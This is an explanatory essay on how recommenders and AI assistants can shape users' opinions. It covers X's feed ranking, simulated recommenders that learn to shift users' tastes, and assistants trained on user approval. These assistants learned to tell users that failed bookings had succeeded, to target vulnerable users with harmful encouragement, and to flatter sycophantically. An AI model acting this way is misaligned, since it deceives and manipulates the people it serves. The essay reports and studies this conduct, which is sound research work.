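X's ranking gave conservative posts a larger boost than liberal ones. One possible reason is the engagement objective. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the ranking promotes whatever draws a response, which in this setting happened to be more conservative material. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán put more weight on the available content. In her view, X's ranking pushes down traditional news outlets, and the loudest remaining voices take their place, whatever their politics.

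The owner's preferences could also explain a right-wing slant in the ranking. Elon Musk had bought Twitter more than six months before the experiment and endorsed Trump about a year after it. But an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company. The ranking could therefore have had a slant without Musk, though his ownership may have added to it. The experiment assigned people to feeds at random but did not vary the ranking's objective, so it can't separate these explanations.

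The changes in exposure also don't match the changes in opinion very well. For Democrats, conservative posts rose from 5.4% of political content on the chronological feed to 9.3% on the ranked one, but their opinions hardly moved. For Republicans and independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet they seem to account for most of the effect. They may have been more open to persuasion, or the replacement of news outlets by activists may have mattered more than the shift in the overall balance. The sample is too small to be confident about differences between the parties, and the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about concluding that people become more conservative simply because they see more conservative posts.

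### How large is 0.12?

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is below the usual threshold for a small effect. If opinions follow a bell curve from most liberal to most conservative, and the whole curve shifts by that much toward the conservative end, a person in the exact middle would move to what was the 55th percentile. A randomly chosen person from the ranked group would be more conservative than a randomly chosen person from the chronological group 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the feed had no effect, so one person's opinions would be little help in guessing which feed they had used.

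The same shift makes a more visible difference to the number of people who hold a given view:

| Share who held the view before | Share after a shift of 0.12 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.8% | 10% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 18% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 27% |

If views follow a bell curve, a change that hardly affects the typical user can noticeably enlarge a fringe, because few people hold views far from the middle. The proportional increase is greater for more extreme views.

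An average of 0.12 could also include very different effects on different people. The average would be about the same if one person in eight moved a full standard deviation and nobody else moved. If the effect on Democrats was zero, and they made up 46% of this group, as they did of the whole sample, the average effect on everyone else would be about 0.22.

The effect on an electorate depends on how many people use the platform. About 21% of American adults, or some 54 million people, say they use X, according to a Pew survey that the philosopher Belén Laspra cites in comments for Science Media Centre Spain. If three quarters of them use the ranked feed, as in the experiment, and it has moved all of these people by 0.12, then about two million people, or roughly 0.8% of all adults, would have changed sides on a question that divides the public evenly. That is probably too high, since the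 experiment included only active users and many people open X rarely. It is also not an estimate of changed votes, because people can become more worried about immigration without changing party, and party identification did not move. Still, majorities of less than one percentage point do decide elections, and a change in which issues people consider urgent can help one side without anyone switching allegiance.

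All these figures rest on the assumption that ranking affects only the person who sees the feed. Laspra points out that X has many journalists and politicians among its users, who carry what they read there into newspapers and parliaments. An experiment that compares individuals can't detect this, since people on both feeds read the same newspapers. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) instead examines the debate as a whole. It finds that a chronological feed consistently makes the debate less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization when individuals switched to one. The debate could become less segregated without anyone changing their mind, because segregation concerns who encounters whose arguments.

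## Can a system learn to change its users instead of serving them?

Switching to X's ranked feed changed some users' opinions, but X's formula doesn't reward such changes, because it scores each post separately. By contrast, a system whose objective is total engagement over many sessions can increase that total by finding what a user likes, or by changing the user into someone easier to please.

### A ten-session example

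Suppose a recommender can show someone either varied or one-sided content for ten sessions. The person clicks on varied content with probability 0.5 each time. They click on one-sided content with probability 0.3 for the first three sessions, but it shifts their tastes, and from the fourth session the probability is 0.7.

| Expected clicks after | 1 session | 3 sessions | 6 sessions | 7 sessions | 10 sessions |
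|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied content | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| One-sided content | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

A learner that looks one session ahead always shows varied content, because varied content yields 0.5 expected clicks and one-sided content yields 0.3. Over ten sessions the totals are 5.0 and 5.8, so a learner that looks that far ahead shows one-sided content. It can learn to do this without being told to change anyone's tastes, as long as people in its data who saw one-sided content early on clicked more later.

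The result depends on the numbers. If the shift raised the probability of a click only to 0.55, one-sided content would get 4.75 clicks over ten sessions, and both learners would show varied content. The argument therefore holds for real people only if content can change their tastes and the new tastes produce enough extra engagement to make up for the clicks lost while changing them.

### The feedback loop

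*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop between people and recommenders. Users' choices become training data, and the trained system influences their next choices, which become training data in turn.

To analyse the loop mathematically, researchers treat the user's preferences as part of the state, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use s for the outward situation, such as the record of past clicks, and a for the system's action. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the user's preferences, together with any beliefs and moods that affect how the user rates things. At each step, the current situation, preferences and action set the probabilities for the next situation and preferences:

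P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

A recommender that counts engagement as it arrives has this total reward, in slightly simplified form:

total = R(s₀, a₀; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂; θ₂) + …

The first action, a₀, affects θ₁, which affects the reward for the second action. Standard methods assume that θ never changes, but a system can still gain reward when it does.

Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of the ten-session result for a simple case in which users have two possible sets of preferences and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by causing the change. In the example, the averages are 0.7 and 0.5, and the system has to plan more than six sessions ahead.

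### What simulated recommenders learned

Rewarding a system only for the next click can fail to stop it from learning to change its users, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as its users. A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users.

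In their clearest test, a game, a learner that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained one point in the next round. A learner rewarded only for the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners didn't. The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this layer, large groups often cooperated, although each learner was still rewarded only for the current round. A company that tries several versions of a feed and keeps whichever retains the most users would be adding a similar outer layer, even if each version predicts only the next click.

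Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less. The outer layer made predictions accurate sooner, but it made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. As a remedy, they proposed rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the game but not in the news recommender.

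*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines recommenders designed to plan ahead. These systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations did not affect users' preferences.

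In one simulation, a program recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing an article from the opposing side made simulated partisans more likely to click on their own side's articles later. With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which a strongly left-wing user clicked only 10% of the time at the start. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists, whom it could not polarize, what they already liked.

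A cruder program earned similar rewards by making ten random recommendations and then sticking with the most-clicked source, so a platform might lose little by ruling out tampering. But the learner ended up tampering every time the researchers retrained it. They suggest, but did not test, combining several models so that only those representing other interests, such as those of content creators, can plan ahead.

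The simulation also assumes that seeing opposing views polarizes people. Nyhan and colleagues found no such effect on Facebook in 2020, though their participants saw only moderately more content from the other side.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict and limit preference shift before a system goes live. They trained a model on simulated users' past choices to forecast how tastes would develop under a new recommender. As a baseline for "natural" change, they used the tastes people would develop if they saw randomly chosen content. They then trained a recommender to score well by all of the user's current, original and natural tastes.

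| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon recommender with all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement, but with content that users would have found worthless by their original tastes. The modified one did much better by the two added standards, as expected, since it was trained on them. It earned 30% less engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a business probably would not. The short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction as the ordinary long-horizon one, but not as far, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it.

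In all three studies, the researchers simulated users whose tastes could change and set up the task so that a system could earn more reward by changing them. The simulations show that common training methods can find such an opportunity, but not how often it exists with real people. Simulation is still the main method where live experiments are impractical, according to *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026). Newer simulations use language models to play the users, which makes the behaviour more varied but doesn't establish that real people's tastes change in the same way.

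Real users may also resist being changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who ignore some recommendations when they notice their opinions drifting. Under the model's assumptions, the recommendations eventually stop directly affecting these users' opinions, but ignoring them also means the users consume less content.

### Assistants that learned whom to manipulate

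An assistant can adapt its words to one person, which gives it more ways to influence that person than a feed has. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) tested what happens when simulated users supply the reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the assistant towards answers the users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with new conversations.

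Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- In therapy-like chats, the assistant encouraged drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
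- On political questions, it strongly agreed with users, however extreme their views.

In these runs every user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated that experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave it to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A small minority can have this effect because an assistant that can tell the two groups apart can get more reward from the minority without losing any from everyone else.

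Most of these results show an assistant exploiting wishes or ignorance that users already had. The therapy conversations lasted a single turn, so the assistant could not gain by changing users first. Only the third setting closely resembles the ten-session example. There, the assistant influenced what users did, and those who took the harmful action enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

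The safeguards worked only in part. Adding standard safety examples had little effect on the therapy assistant, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the problem, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained assistant scored no worse than the original.

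Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. The theory predicts that rewarding an assistant over more steps will make it worse, but rewarding it over as many as ten steps was not clearly worse than rewarding it over one or two. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so the prediction remains largely untested for assistants. Better training methods may soon allow a test. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) proposes a method for rewarding whole conversations, and warns that such training can produce assistants that prolong a chat with repetitive questions without improving it.

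### Whose preferences should judge the result?

Preventing every change in users' preferences would be a mistake, because people's preferences also change when they learn. A music service might introduce someone to jazz, and a tutor might help a bored student enjoy algebra. It is hard to say which changes are acceptable when a person would judge the same change differently before and after it.

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the example of a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first recommendation scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one scores +100, so the total over three steps is +100. The new Bob is happy with the result, but the old Bob would have been appalled. The scores could be the same if the content were jazz, and few people would object, so the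 scores alone can't determine which Bob's preferences should count.

The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a serious weakness in each:

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | It pays to turn Bob into a believer |
| The user's at the end | Bob's earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | The system holds back a user who would have changed for good reasons |
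| Those the user would have had without the system | The system can't help the user to improve on them |
| The user's at each moment, with a ban on influence | The system may be unable to do anything |
| The user's now, counting only the next step | Clickbait still pays |
| Those of one version of the user, chosen as correct | Someone has to make the choice |
| Every version's, with none worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

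Training an assistant on raters' comparisons resembles the second row, because raters judge an answer after it has had its effect on them. The third row can also go wrong, though it looks safest because the system gains nothing from later preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

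The clickbait row also shows a drawback of making systems short-sighted. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less, and only a system that optimizes for longer-term results can account for that loss. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one harmful kind of influence while making another worthwhile for the system.

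Recent work has mostly tried to separate good changes from bad ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, so designers need a standard for judging it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the standard should depend on what caused the change. An assistant should follow a new moral preference that reflects fuller deliberation, but perhaps not one that arose because the person ignored some of the information. This seems more promising than always favouring the earlier or later self, but it requires knowing why someone changed, which clicks don't reveal. It also raises the philosophical question of when a preference is a person's own.

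### Evidence from deployed systems

One condition for the ten-session problem, a reward that extends past the next click, already exists in practice. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system used on several parts of Pinterest that rewards deeper sessions and new uses beyond a person's established interests. Engagement and retention rose in live tests, but that doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed. The system also rewards broadening a person's interests, which is nearly the opposite of narrowing them.

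Even when what people click on changes lastingly, an outside observer may be unable to tell whether the recommender created a new taste or discovered an existing one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign showed users more of a certain kind of content. Their feeds stayed different after the campaign ended because the recommender had learned from their reactions. It had rarely shown them this content before, so they had had little chance to reveal an interest in it.

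For assistants, the best evidence concerns what their training rewards. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users can add to its messages. In a live test, the version trained most strongly on hearts received 28% more of them. Optimizing too hard for hearts could produce a model that kept ending with "Bye! Sending Love!". This sign-off attracted hearts, but the training rewarded individual replies, so it is not evidence of a plan to change users over time.

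Real users also include a minority like the exploitable one in Williams and colleagues' simulation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, while about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than usual. Some users therefore reward potentially harmful answers, but the study is observational and doesn't show that Claude learned to seek those users out.

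None of these studies shows a deployed system changing people's preferences because the change helped it meet its objective. Pedreschi and colleagues' account of the loop implies that researchers would need to follow the same users over time to show this, with records of what the system recommended, how users reacted and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. Platforms own most of this data and rarely release it.

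## What happens when an assistant is trained on its users' approval?

An assistant can earn approval without changing its users, by agreeing with what they already believe. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of preference data, which found that people comparing answers tend to prefer those that match the user's views. Training an assistant on such comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it can turn even a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit.

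### From a slight preference to a habit

A preference model gives each answer a score, r. In the most common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to pick one answer over the other:

P(rater picks A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. For each comparison in the training data, the model incurs a penalty, or loss:

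loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss.

Suppose some users state a false belief, and raters prefer answers that agree with it to answers that correct it 55% of the time, perhaps because the raters don't know the facts either. The average loss is then smallest when agreeable answers score 0.2 points higher than corrections, since σ(0.2) is about 0.55.

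Developers next train the assistant to raise its score, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point:

objective = average score − (1/β) × KL(trained assistant ‖ starting assistant)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two assistants differ in the probabilities they give to possible answers. The number β sets how hard the training pushes for a higher score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the exact solution to this problem:

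new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

If the starting assistant goes along with the false belief 30% of the time, a gap of 0.2 points has these effects:

| Training pressure (β) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant goes along with the false belief | 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% | 96% |

Raters who were almost evenly split can thus produce an assistant that nearly always agrees.

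This example gives all agreeable answers the same score. Shapira and colleagues prove that if scores vary, training increases sycophancy exactly when agreeable answers have a higher average value of e^(β × score) than corrections do. That average gives extra weight to the highest scores, so when β is large, a few agreeable answers with very high scores can make training increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. If the starting assistant never goes along with a false belief, training has no sycophancy to amplify.

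By the same mathematics, training makes corrections more common if raters notice the error and prefer the correction. In tests on several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing responses scored higher for a substantial share of prompts, and that the direction of the gap in scores predicted how the assistant's behaviour would change. They derived a penalty on agreement just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

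### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a strongly sycophantic update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

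Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI also got good results on its standard tests, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing faults in that reward. OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

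In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may help if people tire of flattery. But as the ten-session example showed, optimizing for long-term satisfaction can also reward a system for changing its users. The episode is weak evidence about the effect of thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements.

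### Flattery in a quarrel

A study in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), examined what such agreement does to people. The researchers first measured how often 11 assistants, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirmed what users had done or planned to do. They used 11,587 prompts of three kinds:

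| Prompts | People's rate of affirming | Assistants' average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 everyday requests for advice | 39% | 48% more than people |
| 2,000 Reddit posts about a quarrel in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | not measured | 47% |

The paper reports that assistants overall affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure appears to be in percentage points, since no rate can be 49% higher than zero.

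The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a single reply that either affirmed or criticised what the poster had done. In the third, participants discussed a quarrel from their own past in an eight-turn chat with an assistant that either affirmed or criticised their actions. Afterwards, participants rated themselves on seven-point scales.

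| Effect of affirmation compared with criticism | Imagined quarrel, with varied tone (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, with varied source (801 people) | Real quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Yet participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the affirming assistant 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. If raters judge answers the same way, a preference model will learn to favour replies that make people less willing to apologise.

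Making the tone friendlier or more neutral made no significant difference to the effects on judgement. Telling participants that the reply came from a person or from an AI also made no significant difference to those effects, although they trusted the AI less. Some described the affirming assistant as "objective" or "fair", which may be part of the danger, because people who ask for an outside opinion can mistake their own opinion, repeated back to them, for an independent one.

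The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. In the study of real quarrels, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. The researchers recorded intentions immediately after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

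### Do users want an assistant that disagrees?

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer to 82% of the questions, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions, 45% for the mildly agreeable one and 9% for the strongly agreeable one. All four did about equally well on neutral questions, so the instructions mainly affected how the model responded to pressure.

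The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.4 and 4.3 for the ordinary version. But the two agreeable versions scored no better than the ordinary one. Users may already be getting about as much agreement as they want. If so, training on their approval would discourage developers from making assistants less agreeable, but wouldn't necessarily make assistants more agreeable.

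Participants changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, but they became less confident in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4% with the ordinary one. In a separate task, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its manner more than its accuracy. A developer might hope to add warmth while keeping the accuracy, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that this is difficult. They took answers from real conversations, had a model rewrite them more warmly without changing the content, and trained five models on the rewritten answers.

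The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average, in tests of medical knowledge, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates on these tests ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. Yet most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

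Training three of the models on cold, concise rewrites did not have this effect. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so retraining alone doesn't explain the errors. Instructing two models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025 preprint). None of this training used ratings from users. The study suggests that training a model to use a style people like can also make it agree with them more, though better training methods may be able to produce the style without the added agreement.

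### How agreement can mislead a perfect reasoner

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a sycophantic assistant can harm even users who are not vain or prone to wishful thinking. It models the user as a perfect Bayesian, someone who updates every belief exactly as probability theory requires, whose one mistake is to assume that the assistant's examples are a fair sample of the world.

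Suppose a treatment doesn't work, but the user thinks there is a 70% chance that it does. The user knows that 60% of patients report feeling better if a treatment works, and 40% do if it doesn't. Each good report multiplies the user's odds that the treatment works by 1.5, and each bad report divides them by 1.5.

- An honest assistant passes on 20 typical reports, 8 good and 12 bad. The user's belief that the treatment works falls from 70% to 32%.
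- A sycophantic assistant hears the user's guess that the treatment works and supplies 20 reports typical of a world where it does, 12 good and 8 bad. The user's belief rises to 92%.

The user does the arithmetic correctly in both cases. As reports accumulate, the user approaches certainty of the truth if the assistant is honest, but of the original guess if it is sycophantic.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that, on average, users learn nothing from the sycophantic assistant. Let p(h) be the user's belief in a hypothesis h before the conversation. The user states a guess, h*, with probability p(h*), and the assistant then produces an example, d, with probability p(d|h*). The overall chance of seeing d is therefore the sum of p(d|h*) × p(h*) over all possible guesses. This is also the p(d) that the user divides by in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel:

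average new belief in h = Σ p(d) × [p(d|h) × p(h) / p(d)] = p(h) × Σ p(d|h) = p(h)

The sums run over all possible examples. In the treatment case, 70% of such users would guess that it works and the other 30% that it doesn't. After enough examples, nearly all of them would be almost certain of their own guess. Their average belief that the treatment works would still be 70%, whether or not it does.

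To test the idea on people, the researchers adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that fitted the true rule. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which refutes it.

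| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, though most still failed. The experiment doesn't show that training on approval caused the ordinary chatbot's choices. The chatbot may have treated a guess as a request for examples, or continued the pattern because 8-10-12 is an obvious next step. The puzzle was also short and abstract, and people may reason differently about politics or health.

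### Delusional spirals

Some people have come out of long conversations with chatbots convinced that they had made a great mathematical discovery or were living in a false universe. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases by early 2026, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). The paper models how sycophancy could lead to such beliefs.

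In the model, a claim is either true or false, and the user starts out undecided. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The bot then has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. It either reports one of them at random or says whatever will best support the user's opinion, even if that means inventing evidence. The researchers varied how often the bot flattered the user and simulated 10,000 conversations at each rate. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

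Spirals were very rare with a bot that never flattered. They became significantly more common when the bot flattered only 10% of the time, and half of all users spiralled when it flattered constantly. An early lean one way made the user more likely to voice that opinion, which led the bot to give more support for it. A bot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals.

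Chandra and colleagues then tried two safeguards. Restricting the bot to true statements helped, but it could still mislead users by selecting truths that fit their beliefs. Warning users how the bot worked helped more, because they could then estimate from its replies how often it was flattering them. Spirals became much rarer, but when the bot flattered between 10% and 50% of the time, they were still more common than with an impartial bot. Above 50%, users soon recognised the flattery and stopped relying on the bot. With both safeguards in place, a bot limited to true statements misled warned users more often than one that could lie, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

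By probability theory, a perfect reasoner who starts undecided and correctly understands the bot's strategy can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the rates of flattery that the user considers possible. Real users reason less well, but they can also ask a friend or look something up, which the model doesn't include. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase in risk could affect many people, quoting a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 0.1% of a billion users is a million.

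### Flattering advice and actual decisions

The strongest evidence against the gloomier predictions comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). About 1,500 Americans worked on a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing a payment with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

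The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet the gap between participants who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% expected the gap to grow, as it should have if participants had taken these considerations at face value. Participants also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

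A more sycophantic version, in which 77% of considerations supported the participant's leaning, left the gap about as wide as it was without a chatbot. The extra flattery therefore removed the advice's moderating effect but did not make people more extreme than having no chatbot did. This chatbot still raised opposing points and useful facts, whereas Batista and Griffiths' sycophantic assistant supplies only examples that fit the user's guess. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it.

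These results are hard to compare with the results on quarrels. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared using an ordinary chatbot with using none. Most people also have less pride at stake in a tax calculation than in an argument with a sister. Neither study followed people over months of use. Participants who used AI at least weekly moderated their choices more after talking to the chatbot, perhaps because experience teaches people to discount flattery, or because people who are less easily swayed use AI more.

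### Are newer assistants less sycophantic?

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance showed no significant trend since 2024. Participants in their experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that extra flattery does not increase approval, though a company might have commercial reasons to try it.

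Other tests give very different results, depending on what they measure. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a panel of recent models scored at or near 0% on simple tests of sycophancy, such as whether a model accepts a false premise or retracts a correct answer under pressure. But when given the same quarrel from each side, in a test of only ten prompts, the models often told both parties that they were not to blame. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of stories and found that the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini did this 25% of the time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy was less common in Gemini 3.0 than in Gemini 2.0, but came with a greater loss of truthfulness when it occurred.

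Longer conversations are harder for the models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 scenarios in which a simulated user repeats a request, cites personal experience or pushes back over five messages. The models tended to give in, though the test is probably harder than ordinary use because the researchers favoured scenarios that another model had failed. When told to prioritise accuracy, the models tended to become cold and ignore what users had said about their feelings. *FIGS* therefore scores agreement and empathy separately, so that a model doesn't lose marks for sympathising with someone whose claim it rejects.

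### When is it reasonable to agree?

Many tests of sycophancy would give a perfect score to an assistant that never changed its answer, even though it would be useless to a user who had spotted a real mistake. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that deferring to a user's false claim is largely a misapplication of the useful ability to revise an answer given new information. The researchers added wrong answers to factual questions and varied their supposed source. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic adopted the wrong answer more often when it was attributed to an expert or a reference work than when it was attributed to the user. The models also deferred to the user about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain if deference is simply a way of pleasing the user.

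This doesn't rule out approval training as a cause. If raters reward agreement, an assistant may learn to give users' claims too much weight, and then do so regardless of who will read the answer. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.
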